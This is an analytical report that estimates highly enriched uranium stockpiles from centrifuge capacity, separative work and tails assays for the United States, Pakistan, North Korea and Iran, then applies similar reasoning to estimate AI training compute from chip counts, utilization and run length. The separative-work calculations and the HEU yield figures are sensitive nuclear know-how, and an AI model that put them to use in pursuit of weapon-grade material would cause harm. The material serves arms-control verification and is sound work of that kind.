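F and P are the kilograms of feed and product, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in the product, tails or feed. Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235. If the tails contain 0.3 percent, producing 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent takes about 218 kg of natural uranium and leaves about 217 kg of tails.

To calculate the effort, physicists assign each kilogram of uranium a "value" that depends only on its enrichment:

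$$V(x) = (2x - 1)\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. Separative work is the total value of the product and tails (T kilograms) minus the value of the feed:

$$\text{SWU} = P\,V(x_P) + T\,V(x_T) - F\,V(x_F)$$

For 1 kg of 90 percent uranium, this gives:

$$1.758 + 217.25 \times 5.771 - 218.25 \times 4.869 \approx 193 \text{ SWU}$$

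A centrifuge does roughly the same amount of separative work in a year with natural or already enriched uranium, so analysts can estimate a plant's capacity by adding up the capacities of its centrifuges. A hall of 2,000 centrifuges that each deliver 4 SWU a year has a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. It can make about 41 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium a year, or one and a half significant quantities, from 9 tonnes of natural uranium.

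The table changes one assumption at a time for the same 2,000 machines.

| Assumption changed | SWU per kg | Feed per kg | 90 percent uranium per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 193 | 218 kg | 41 kg |
| 3 SWU per machine | 193 | 218 kg | 31 kg |
| 5 SWU per machine | 193 | 218 kg | 52 kg |
| Tails of 0.2 percent | 227 | 176 kg | 35 kg |
| Tails of 0.4 percent | 170 | 288 kg | 47 kg |
| Feed already enriched to 3.5 percent | 71 | 28 kg | 112 kg |
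| Machines run 80 percent of the time | 193 | 218 kg | 33 kg |

Starting from uranium already enriched to 3.5 percent, a typical level for reactor fuel, nearly triples the output, because almost two-thirds of the enrichment work goes into reaching that level from natural uranium. Even if an analyst knows the exact number of centrifuges, errors in machine capacity, tails and downtime can together put the estimate off by a factor of almost three. The hall makes 21 kg a year with 3 SWU machines, 0.2 percent tails and 20 percent downtime, but 59 kg with 5 SWU machines, 0.4 percent tails and no downtime.

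### The United States

Von Hippel and colleagues based their 1986 estimate of American weapon-grade uranium on government figures, so they did not need to count machines. The government had published how much separative work its three enrichment plants, in Tennessee, Kentucky and Ohio, did each year and how much uranium-235 they left in the tails. It had also said that it enriched all the uranium in its weapons between 1944 and 1964.

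The plants produced about 157 million SWU by mid-1964. In this step, the group used an enrichment level of 94 percent, which takes about 202 SWU per kilogram, so the total was enough for 775 tonnes of uranium at that level. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the plants made nothing else and always used natural uranium as feed.

Von Hippel and colleagues made two corrections before deducting uranium for other uses. First, they did not know when in 1964 production for weapons had ended. Stopping six months earlier would have given a total of about 740 tonnes, so they used 758 ± 18 tonnes. Second, around 1956 the plants needed more natural uranium than the government had bought, and Cochran and his colleagues at NRDC inferred that the operators had extracted more uranium-235 from their old tails. Doing this for two years would have reduced production by 26 tonnes. Von Hippel and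 colleagues subtracted half of that, 13 ± 13 tonnes, which left 745 ± 22 tonnes.

| Step | Tonnes of weapon-grade uranium |
|---|---|
| Separative work through 1964, after corrections for timing and feed | 745 ± 22 |
| Low-enriched fuel for plutonium production reactors | −11 |
| Low-enriched fuel for civilian power reactors | −12 |
| HEU fuel for the Savannah River reactors, through 1989 | −41 |
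| Naval fuel | −11 |
| HEU for research and other civilian reactors, through 1989 | −25 |
| Military exports to Britain and France | −6 |
| Nuclear tests | −20 |
| Remainder | 619 ± 31 |
| Processing losses and unidentified stocks outside weapons | about −70 |
| In weapons or available for them | about 550 ± 60 |

To estimate the deduction for naval fuel, the group used the specifications of a submarine core that the United States had considered offering to France in 1959. The core held 40 kg of uranium-235, which, together with the time submarines ran between refuelings, suggested about 3 grams per horsepower of a ship's rated propulsion. The group then estimated, ship by ship, how many cores the Navy had needed by 1965. Testimony by Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the naval reactor program, showed that the Navy bought cores years in advance and had about 1.25 spare cores for every reactor.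 The total was about 10 tonnes of uranium-235, equivalent to 11 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium, with an error of 50 percent.

The largest deduction was for the Savannah River reactors, which ran on HEU from 1968. Their heat output implied that they needed about 52 tonnes of uranium-235 from then until 1984, including the material tied up in the fuel cycle. Recycled fuel could supply about 28 tonnes of this, so the other 24 had to come from the stockpile.

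The group had even less evidence of how much uranium nuclear tests had used. The United States had carried out more than 700 tests by 1983, equal to about 3 percent of the number of warheads it then had, so the group assumed that tests had used about 3 percent of the uranium.

The estimate subtracts 50 tonnes, plus or minus 50, in case the government held HEU for other, unidentified purposes. There was almost no evidence for this allowance, which accounts for more than half of the final error. Without it, and with losses of 2 or 3 percent, the estimate would have been about 600 tonnes. Cochran's team did a similar calculation with essentially the same result but preferred 500 tonnes, at the low end of the range. The government did not release its own history of HEU production until 2006.

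This method depended on published capacity. Von Hippel and colleagues could not find enough public information to make any comparable estimate of Soviet HEU.

### Pakistan

Pakistan began building a centrifuge plant at Kahuta in the 1970s under the metallurgist A.Q. Khan. It does not publish the number or performance of its centrifuges. IPFM's *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* (2010) therefore uses fragmentary evidence to construct several possible histories of Pakistan's enrichment capacity.

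Public evidence of Pakistan's enrichment capacity includes an American official's remark that about 3,000 centrifuges were running at Kahuta by 1991. It also includes plans for 5,832 centrifuges, which Khan's smuggling network had given to a South African company that was to build a plant for Libya. The plans mentioned Pakistani test results, so they probably resembled a Pakistani design. Pakistan also bought 5,000 ring magnets from China in 1995, enough for the bearings of perhaps several thousand more centrifuges.

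Enrichment capacity depends on the type of centrifuge as well as the number. Pakistan's early P-1 centrifuge delivered about 3 SWU a year and its successor, the P-2, about 5, so 3,000 machines would provide about 9,000 SWU a year if they were P-1s and 15,000 if they were P-2s. IPFM assumed that Pakistan had moved to the P-2 and reached 15,000 SWU a year by 1990, and that capacity stayed at that level until the country's nuclear tests in 1998. For the years after the tests, the panel considered three possibilities: no growth, a doubling to 30,000 SWU a year, or a tripling to 45,000.

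These histories gave between 1.6 and 3.8 tonnes of HEU by 2010, with tails of 0.2 to 0.3 percent. IPFM estimated 2.7 tonnes, plus or minus 1, which fits a capacity of 30,000 SWU and 0.3 percent tails. The 1998 tests would have used about 0.1 tonnes.

Pakistan may have stopped making HEU in 1991 to get American sanctions lifted, though Khan denied it. IPFM found that a pause would not have changed the total. The plant would have kept making low-enriched uranium, which Pakistan could presumably have used as feed for HEU later, so the enrichment work would not have been lost.

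The panel separately checked these HEU estimates against Pakistan's uranium mining. Pakistan had mined only about 800 tonnes of natural uranium since 1980, and the largest estimate would have required 821. A capacity of 45,000 SWU with tails of 0.4 percent would have required more than the country had. This kind of limit also covers any undiscovered enrichment hall, which would need uranium feed too. At 0.3 percent tails, 800 tonnes of natural uranium makes at most about 3.7 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium. Uninspected imports could raise this limit, and Pakistan may have received some uranium from China in 1982.

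IPFM's *Countries* pages put Pakistan's stock at 5.3 tonnes, plus or minus 1.5, at the beginning of 2024, about twice the 2010 estimate. If the 2010 figure was right, Pakistan has since added about 200 kg a year, which takes close to 40,000 SWU and about 44 tonnes of natural uranium annually. It was mining about 40 tonnes a year in 2010 and planned to reach 60, so the increase is possible, but it would use nearly all the uranium Pakistan is thought to have. Pakistan could also enrich uranium recovered from the spent fuel of its plutonium reactors. As in 2010, IPFM attributes its wide margin to uncertainty about uranium supply, Kahuta's operating history, and a possible second plant at Gadwal.

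### North Korea

In November 2010, North Korean officials took Hecker to a centrifuge hall at Yongbyon. IPFM quotes his description of centrifuges about 20 cm wide and 1.8 metres high. His hosts said they were making reactor fuel enriched to an average of 3.5 percent uranium-235 and leaving 0.27 percent in the tails.

Lewis and Lair (2025), in *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*, estimate that this hall holds 1,968 centrifuges, each with a capacity of 4 SWU a year. At the tails assay Hecker's hosts described, it could make about 1.7 tonnes of reactor fuel or about 39 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. To make weapon-grade material, the operators would need to rearrange the connections between centrifuges or pass the uranium through more than once, but the building would look the same from above.

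North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un touring one centrifuge hall in September 2024 and another in January 2025. The photographs gave outsiders their first new look at the country's centrifuges in more than a decade. Lewis and Lair, at the Middlebury Institute in California, placed the halls at Kangson, a site south of Pyongyang, and Yongbyon, and used the photographs to work out how many centrifuges each hall held. They count 164 centrifuges in each cascade, or connected group of machines.

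| Hall | Completed | Machines | HEU per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangson | 2003 | 3,936 | 73 kg |
| Yongbyon, hall shown to Hecker | 2010 | 1,968 | 37 kg |
| Yongbyon, second hall | 2013 | 2,624 | 49 kg |
| Yongbyon annex | 2022 | 1,968 | 37 kg |
| Kangson annex | 2024 | 1,968 | 37 kg |
| Total | | 12,464 | 232 kg |

The figure of 4 SWU per machine comes from North Korean scientists, but other evidence supports it. Khan supplied North Korea with P-2 centrifuges in exchange for missiles, and the parts the country imported in the early 2000s fit that design, as does the appearance of its machines.

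VERTIC, one of the groups behind the Monte Carlo model of North Korea's stockpile, made its own centrifuge count. According to Straight Arrow's *Analysts uncovered North Korea's largest nuclear expansion yet*, VERTIC's analysts matched the photographs to satellite images, built 3D models of the rows, and used repeating reflections on the machines to count them. They found a total of about 10,500 centrifuges in Kangson's main hall and the three halls at Yongbyon. Lewis and Lair's figures for the same halls add up to 10,496. The agreement is good evidence that both teams read the photographs correctly, but both counts depend on what North Korea chose to photograph.

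### A new hall, from its roof and from inside

A new building at Yongbyon, begun in December 2024, was a test of how well analysts could estimate a centrifuge hall before seeing inside. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) measured the building at about 120 by 47 metres, almost the same as Kangson's 116 by 47. Construction images also showed pillars, which probably indicated a suspended floor to protect the spinning centrifuges from vibration.

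Lewis and Lair estimated the new building's capacity from the floor area of its central hall, which was about 95 metres long and 24 wide, or 2,280 square metres. Kangson's main hall has about 0.7 square metres of floor for each centrifuge, but North Korea had packed its later halls more tightly, so they tried three smaller figures. At just under 0.6 square metres per centrifuge, the new building would hold 3,936 machines and make 73 kg of HEU a year. At 0.5, it would hold 4,592 and make 85 kg. At a little over 0.4, which they called a worst case, it would hold 5,248 and make 98 kg.

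Kim visited the finished plant on 3 June 2026, and photographs from the visit showed centrifuges on two floors. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA: North Korea builds new uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon* (2026) reports that the IAEA matched the photographs to the Yongbyon building and concluded that the building could hold up to 28 cascades.

Analysts still disagree by a factor of two about the number of centrifuges. 38 North's *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) cites an expert who counts about 4,600, almost exactly Lewis and Lair's middle case. Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC* gives VERTIC's count as 9,184, with a yearly output of about 160 kg. Both counts have 28 cascades. At 164 centrifuges each, 28 cascades would hold 4,592, exactly half of VERTIC's number, so the dispute may be over whether a cascade has 164 centrifuges or 328,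 or whether the 28 cascades fill one floor or both. If VERTIC is right, Lewis and Lair's worst case was much too low, because they could not tell from a satellite image of a roof how many floors of centrifuges were under it.

38 North also cites an output of 100 to 200 kg a year for the hall. With 4,600 machines of 4 SWU each, the formula gives about 95 kg at 0.3 percent tails, so 200 kg would require machines with about twice that capacity. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* reports that state media called the new centrifuges "more sophisticated", but North Korea has an interest in saying so.

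IPFM's *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) gives VERTIC's estimate for the whole country as 90,900 SWU, or about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. That implies about 242 SWU per kilogram. Lewis and Lair's figures imply about 215, and the worked example uses 193. At 193, the same machines would make about 470 kg a year. A lower tails assay, higher enrichment or time lost to maintenance could each explain a higher figure per kilogram, so two teams can agree on capacity and still publish different amounts of HEU.

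Estimating a stockpile from capacity also requires an operating history. At Kangson's estimated output, ten more years of operation would add about 730 kg. VERTIC's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* estimated in 2025 that the country could have made up to 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes of HEU by the end of that year. Its earlier range, for the end of 2023, was 280 kg to 2.1 tonnes. The range narrowed partly because the photographs showed more machines in the newer halls than VERTIC had assumed, and partly because VERTIC dropped many of the operating histories it had previously considered possible. New photographs of the halls cannot show whether it was right to drop them.

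SIPRI's table of HEU stocks for the start of 2024 still gives no number for North Korea, listing its total, its weapon stock and even its production status as "uncertain".

### Hidden halls and unknown machines

Changing the assumed tails assay from 0.3 percent to 0.2 or 0.4 percent alters the estimated output by about 15 percent, but missing an enrichment hall can cause a much larger error. In 2017, an analyst who knew only about the two halls at Yongbyon would have estimated 86 kg of HEU a year using Lewis and Lair's assumptions. Researchers did not publicly identify Kangson until 2018. If it was already running at full capacity, it was making another 73 kg a year, so the estimate would have missed 46 percent of North Korea's output.

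Enrichment halls are hard to find because they are small and have few distinctive features. Yongbyon's second hall covers only about 1,300 square metres, less than a large supermarket, and could make almost 50 kg of HEU a year. The plant needs no cooling towers and releases nothing that a distant detector would pick up. Kangson looked so much like an ordinary industrial building that analysts argued about its purpose for years. 38 North warns that there may be others, and *North Korean Fissile Material* notes that nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows the full extent of production, especially of HEU.

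Photographs are also a poor guide to a machine's performance, which depends on the speed, length and material of the rotor inside its casing. VERTIC assumes 3.7 to 4.7 SWU because the casings match a known European design, the G-2, from which Pakistan copied the P-2, but it acknowledges that North Korea could have improved the inside. If North Korea had raised the output of every machine from 4 SWU to 6, estimates for all the halls would be a third too low, however carefully the machines were counted.

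Estimates of yearly HEU output can also be too high, because most assume that every known centrifuge runs full-time on weapon-grade uranium, while some may be making fuel for the Experimental Light Water Reactor. The cascades in the photographs resemble designs for low-enriched uranium. VERTIC points out that North Korea could have other, undisclosed cascades for the final steps, or could send enriched uranium through the same ones again. If it makes reactor fuel in the known halls and HEU in an unknown one, the estimate could be about right by coincidence.

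The American estimate had none of these problems, because the government had published the total enrichment work done by its plants. Its error came almost entirely from estimating what happened to the uranium after enrichment. For Pakistan and North Korea, subtracting the uranium used in their few nuclear tests hardly changes the result, and nearly all the uncertainty is about the plants' capacity and how long they have run.

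### Iran

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors counted Iran's centrifuges and weighed its uranium, so outsiders could know how much HEU it had without estimating from enrichment capacity. SIPRI put the stock at 0.12 tonnes at the start of 2024, with no error margin, in the same table that gives Pakistan's as 5.3 ± 1.5 tonnes.

The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's stockpile is 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency dates the estimate to 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign that day, which the United States joined, and Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since. The agency says it cannot establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location.

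Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) notes that inspectors should normally verify material like this every month. By November 2026 they had been unable to do so for 17 months. The only Iranian site they had inspected in that time was the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent. The 440.9 kg figure is precise only for the day the bombing began, though news reports still use it as Iran's current stock. Some of the uranium may be under rubble, and Iran may have moved or further enriched the rest.

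Analysts can't simply switch to the capacity method, because they don't know how many centrifuges survived. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but the day before the strikes began, Iran had declared another, at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the IAEA says it does not know exactly where the plant is, what state it is in, or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, which was among the targets.

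A small enrichment plant would matter far more in Iran than in North Korea because Iran has a stock of uranium already enriched to 60 percent. At the same 0.3 percent tails as in the worked example, making 90 percent uranium from 60 percent feed takes about 4.5 SWU per kilogram, compared with 193 from natural uranium. Iran has therefore already done about 98 percent of the enrichment work on that stock. If the uranium is still usable, a hall too small to change an estimate of North Korea's yearly output could convert much of it.

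Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that it could not discuss renewed monitoring while the United States was threatening further attacks. At a meeting of the agency's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). If inspectors return, they can weigh the uranium they find and compare it with the 440.9 kg. They would then have to work out whether any missing material was destroyed, is still buried, or went to a site they have never seen.

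## Training compute estimated from chips and running time

Outsiders have to guess how much separative work a North Korean centrifuge does, but Nvidia publishes the peak speed of the chips it sells. An analyst who knows which chips trained a model therefore starts with one reliable number and has to find three others:

$$\text{training compute (FLOP)} = N \times S \times U \times t$$

N is the number of chips, S the peak speed of each in FLOP/s, U the utilization, and t the length of the run in seconds.

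Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies this to ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI published in 2020. OpenAI wrote that one version, iGPT-L, had trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an older Nvidia chip, and the figure is the number of chips multiplied by the number of days, so it doesn't matter whether OpenAI used 100 chips for 25 days or 250 for 10. The V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers, a day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch assumed 30 percent utilization:

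$$2{,}500 \times 86{,}400 \times 1.25 \times 10^{14} \times 0.3 \approx 8.1 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

The same calculation for 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent utilization gives:

$$100{,}000 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 90 \times 86{,}400 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is about 38,000 times ImageGPT's training compute. The formula only multiplies its inputs together, so a 20 percent error in any one of them makes the result 20 percent wrong.

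Epoch prefers to calculate training operations from a model's size and training data when it can, because that method does not require assuming a utilization rate. The hardware formula is most useful when the developer does not disclose the model's size or training data, as is usually the case for the largest models.

### Peak speed and number format

A chip's data sheet lists several peak speeds, because the chip calculates faster with numbers stored in fewer bits. The analyst has to choose the speed for the format used in training, but the developer doesn't always say which format that was.

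*100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball 2024), from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a peak speed of 9.9×10¹⁹ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers for a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, and twice that with 8-bit numbers. In practice the gain from 8-bit is smaller, because AI companies were getting up to 40 percent utilization in 16-bit but only 35 percent in 8-bit. At those rates, the cluster would perform about 3.4×10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days in 16-bit, or 6×10²⁶ in 8-bit.

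Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, although the 8-bit operation is less precise. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can therefore report a much higher FLOP count, or cross a much higher FLOP threshold, with the same chips in the same number of days.

For older models, analysts infer the number format from the date and the developer. Most models from before 2019 used 32-bit numbers. A large company in 2020 had engineers who could make 16-bit training work and good reason to save the money, so Epoch assumed 16-bit for ImageGPT. The V100 is about eight times slower in 32-bit arithmetic, so assuming 32-bit would have reduced the estimate to about 10²¹ FLOP.

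An analyst who copies the wrong speed from a chip's data sheet can also get an estimate twice as high as it should be. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that Nvidia lists a second, higher speed for the A100, the chip before the H100, which assumes the chip can skip some of the numbers in a calculation. Skipping them helps when people use a finished model but not during training.

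### Counting the chips

Companies sometimes announce the size of a cluster, as Elon Musk's company xAI did with Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. When they don't, analysts can use satellite images, which show when halls and cooling equipment are finished, and building permits and applications to power companies, which may give the planned size of a site.

Power is especially useful for estimating the number of chips at a site because each chip uses a predictable amount. According to Patel and Nishball, an H100 draws 700 watts and the rest of its server draws about 575 watts per chip. Storage and networking add 10 percent, for a total of about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Patel and Nishball round this up to 150 megawatts for 100,000 chips, so a site that can supply 300 megawatts to its computers can run about 200,000 H100s.

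Power per chip changes with each generation, however. Analysts therefore convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centers, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts it into H100-equivalents. The results imply about 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2023 but only 1.1 at the end of 2025, because OpenAI had added newer chips that do more work per watt. Applying the 2023 ratio to the 2025 power capacity would have underestimated OpenAI's computing capacity by more than 40 percent.

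Analysts can also estimate compute from the cost of training. Anthropic has indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million buys 15 million H100-hours, enough for about 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP in 16-bit at 40 percent utilization. Epoch AI estimates 3.4×10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 1.1×10²⁵ to 1.0×10²⁶, because "a few tens of millions" is vague and the price per hour is also a guess.

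### Running time and utilization

A model's release date shows only that training had ended by then. Developers may spend months testing and refining a model before releasing it, so training dates estimated by counting back from the release can be months off.

For example, Epoch AI thinks that training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. It estimates that the run lasted 90 to 165 days on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. The chip count comes partly from satellite images. Together, the low figures give 86 million chip-hours and the high ones 396 million, or between 1.2×10²⁶ and 5.6×10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit at 40 percent utilization.

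An earlier list by Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5's training compute at only 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP, apparently based on the model's test scores. Even with the smallest cluster and the shortest run, the hardware estimate would be that low only if utilization were about 21 percent. That is possible but low for a company with OpenAI's experience, so the estimate from test scores is probably too low.

Developers publish utilization even less often than chip counts, so analysts usually take a figure from similar runs. Epoch AI collected some measured rates from the years up to about 2021. GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, reached about 25 percent, and Google's LaMDA reached 56.5 percent. A team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft worked hard to maximize utilization and reached 43 to 52 percent.

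Chips in a very large cluster lose time to breakdowns as well as to waiting for data. Patel and Nishball calculate that if each network link failed once in five years on average, a new cluster of 100,000 H100s would have its first failure after about 26 minutes. After a failure, a simple system goes back to the last saved copy of the model. If it saves a copy every 100 steps and each step takes two seconds, one failure can waste up to 229 chip-days. Many companies have found faster ways to recover, but hardware failures still reduce utilization.

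Combining run length and utilization figures from different sources can make the estimate too high. If the run length includes days when the cluster was down, the utilization has to include them too, rather than being measured only while everything was working.

Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because the model has to write out long answers before it can learn from them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent utilization for pretraining on the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower connections. For reinforcement learning, the main text assumes 5 to 20 percent and the appendix 1 to 10 percent. Under either assumption, a chip-hour of reinforcement learning generally yields fewer FLOP than one of pretraining, so an analyst who has only the total chip-hours needs to know how the developer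 divided them between the two.

### GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training hardware. The figures analysts use come from another SemiAnalysis article, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). Its free part says only that the information came from "many sources". The details were for paying subscribers, but they soon appeared on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

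A copy of the leaked text, Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens*, gives about 25,000 A100s, 90 to 100 days, and 32 to 36 percent utilization. It blames the low utilization partly on "an absurd number of failures" that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies. An A100 peaks at 3.12×10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit, so the middle of each range gives:

$$25{,}000 \times 3.12 \times 10^{14} \times 0.34 \times 95 \times 86{,}400 \approx 2.2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

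The leaked total for GPT-4 is 2.15×10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI uses 2.1×10²⁵. Taking the lowest value of both ranges gives 1.9×10²⁵, and taking the highest gives 2.4×10²⁵. This small margin assumes that the leak is accurate. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" estimate, its least certain category, because the hardware and the length of the run come from secondhand reporting.

SemiAnalysis' own figures are also inconsistent. A year after the leak, Patel and Nishball gave the same total and the same 90 to 100 days, but about 20,000 A100s instead of 25,000. The smaller cluster would have needed about 42 percent utilization, well above the 32 to 36 percent in the leak. Perhaps the total came from counting operations, since the leak also gave the model's size and the amount of training data. In that case, the chips and days would not be separate evidence for the total, and the utilization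 may have been calculated from the other figures.

In June 2023, before the SemiAnalysis article, the programmer George Hotz said that GPT-4 consisted of eight parts with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. SemiAnalysis described sixteen parts with about 111 billion each, which comes to almost the same total. The Decoder called the rumours credible and quoted Soumith Chintala, a founder of the AI software project PyTorch, who said he "might have heard the same". But these reports may all come from one person, and Hotz's and SemiAnalysis's accounts differ on how the model was built.

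The best later support comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to AIwire (2024), he said in March 2024 that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and that training it on a single chip would take a thousand years. A chip performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the peak of an H100, would complete 3.2×10²⁵ FLOP in that time. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* reports that Huang put the compute needed to train a model of this scale at 30 billion quadrillion operations, or 3×10²⁵.

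This is about 40 percent above the leaked total, which is close for round numbers in a speech. Nvidia made the chips, so Huang could well have known the real figures, but he could also have been repeating figures that had been public for eight months.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI has been more open than OpenAI about its hardware, though not in a way that settles the matter. Tom's Hardware reported Musk's statement that pretraining for Grok 3 took ten times as much compute as for Grok 2 and ran on 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI used such statements and the available hardware to estimate 4.6×10²⁶ FLOP. It labels this "high-precision", though the most important inputs came from the developer's own publicity.

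With 100,000 H100s, a run of that size would take about 135 days in 16-bit at 40 percent utilization, or 77 days in 8-bit at 35 percent. Both durations are plausible. Musk's comparison with Grok 2 implies a lower figure, since Epoch estimates that Grok 2 took 3.0×10²⁵ FLOP, and ten times that is 3×10²⁶. The two estimates for Grok 3 differ by a factor of about 1.5, which isn't much given that "ten times" may be rounded and the Grok 2 estimate has its own error. Both estimates are well above 10²⁶, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names Grok 3 as the first model in its dataset to pass that mark.

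Grok 4's training compute is harder to estimate. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports xAI's statement that it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. This ratio is of little use for estimating the total without knowing how much compute Grok 3's reinforcement learning used. If pretraining compute was the same for both models, and reinforcement learning was 1 percent of Grok 3's 4.6×10²⁶ FLOP, Grok 4 took about 5.0×10²⁶ FLOP in total. If it was 10 percent, Grok 4 took about 8.7×10²⁶ FLOP.

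Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took roughly 5×10²⁶ FLOP and, in another analysis, 246 million H100-hours. Both figures can be right only if each chip averaged about 5.6×10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That rate is 57 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak, which would be very high for a large run, especially one with a lot of reinforcement learning. The same rate is 28 percent of the 8-bit peak, which is more ordinary. So either xAI trained largely in 8-bit, or at least one of the figures is wrong. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague and leave significant uncertainty about both figures.

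The same analysis estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. It multiplies the chip-hours by 700 watts, by 2.03 for other equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and power losses, and by 0.75 because chips draw less than their maximum on average. This estimate can't be used to check the chip-hours, since it is calculated from them. But someone with records of the electricity or gas Colossus used could reverse the calculation to estimate the site's total computing, much as a record of a reactor's heat gives its total fissions. They would still have to find out what the computing was for.

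### Compute by developer

For most models newer than Grok 4, outsiders have no announced cluster size to start from, but they have better estimates of how much computing power each company uses in total. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for five leading developers, covering research, training and inference (running finished models for users). An earlier Epoch article, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), explains the evidence for each company.

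| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own figures for data center power |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's total, minus other uses |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's memo, spending, one large site |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's total, minus other uses |
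| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | Two data centers in Memphis |

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its power capacity over time. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips from these figures, Epoch had to assume which generations of chips OpenAI was using, and uncertainty about this causes much of the range.

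OpenAI's spending gives a second estimate of its computing capacity. Epoch AI cites media reports that OpenAI paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 910,000 H100s for the year. Epoch's power-based estimates show OpenAI's capacity growing from 386,000 to 1,743,000 H100-equivalents during 2025, which averages about 900,000 if the growth rate was steady. The match is partly luck, because outsiders don't know what OpenAI pays per hour, but it makes a large error in the power-based figure less likely.

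The evidence on Anthropic is weaker and less consistent. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, more than 70 percent of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only a little over 40 percent of OpenAI's, which would suggest roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity too late in the year to add much to the annual bill. It also points to an Amazon campus in Indiana that gave Anthropic around 500,000 H100-equivalents, in addition to the chips Anthropic rented elsewhere.

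At Google and Meta, the main difficulty is finding out who uses the chips. Epoch estimates that Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, far more than OpenAI was renting. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and companies that pay to use its Gemini models. DeepMind shares the other half with services such as recommendations. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range in the table because most of its chips were in two data centers that outsiders knew well.

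Inference makes it hard to decide which chips to count in a company's compute total. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI's figures presumably leave out the chips Microsoft uses for this. Epoch AI thinks including them might raise OpenAI's total by about 25 percent, and by 50 percent at most.

### One model's share of the chips

A data center's capacity is a poor guide to the size of any one training run, because a modern site could do many. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month, or around 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. A satellite image can't show whether the site is doing one very large run, dozens of smaller ones, or none.

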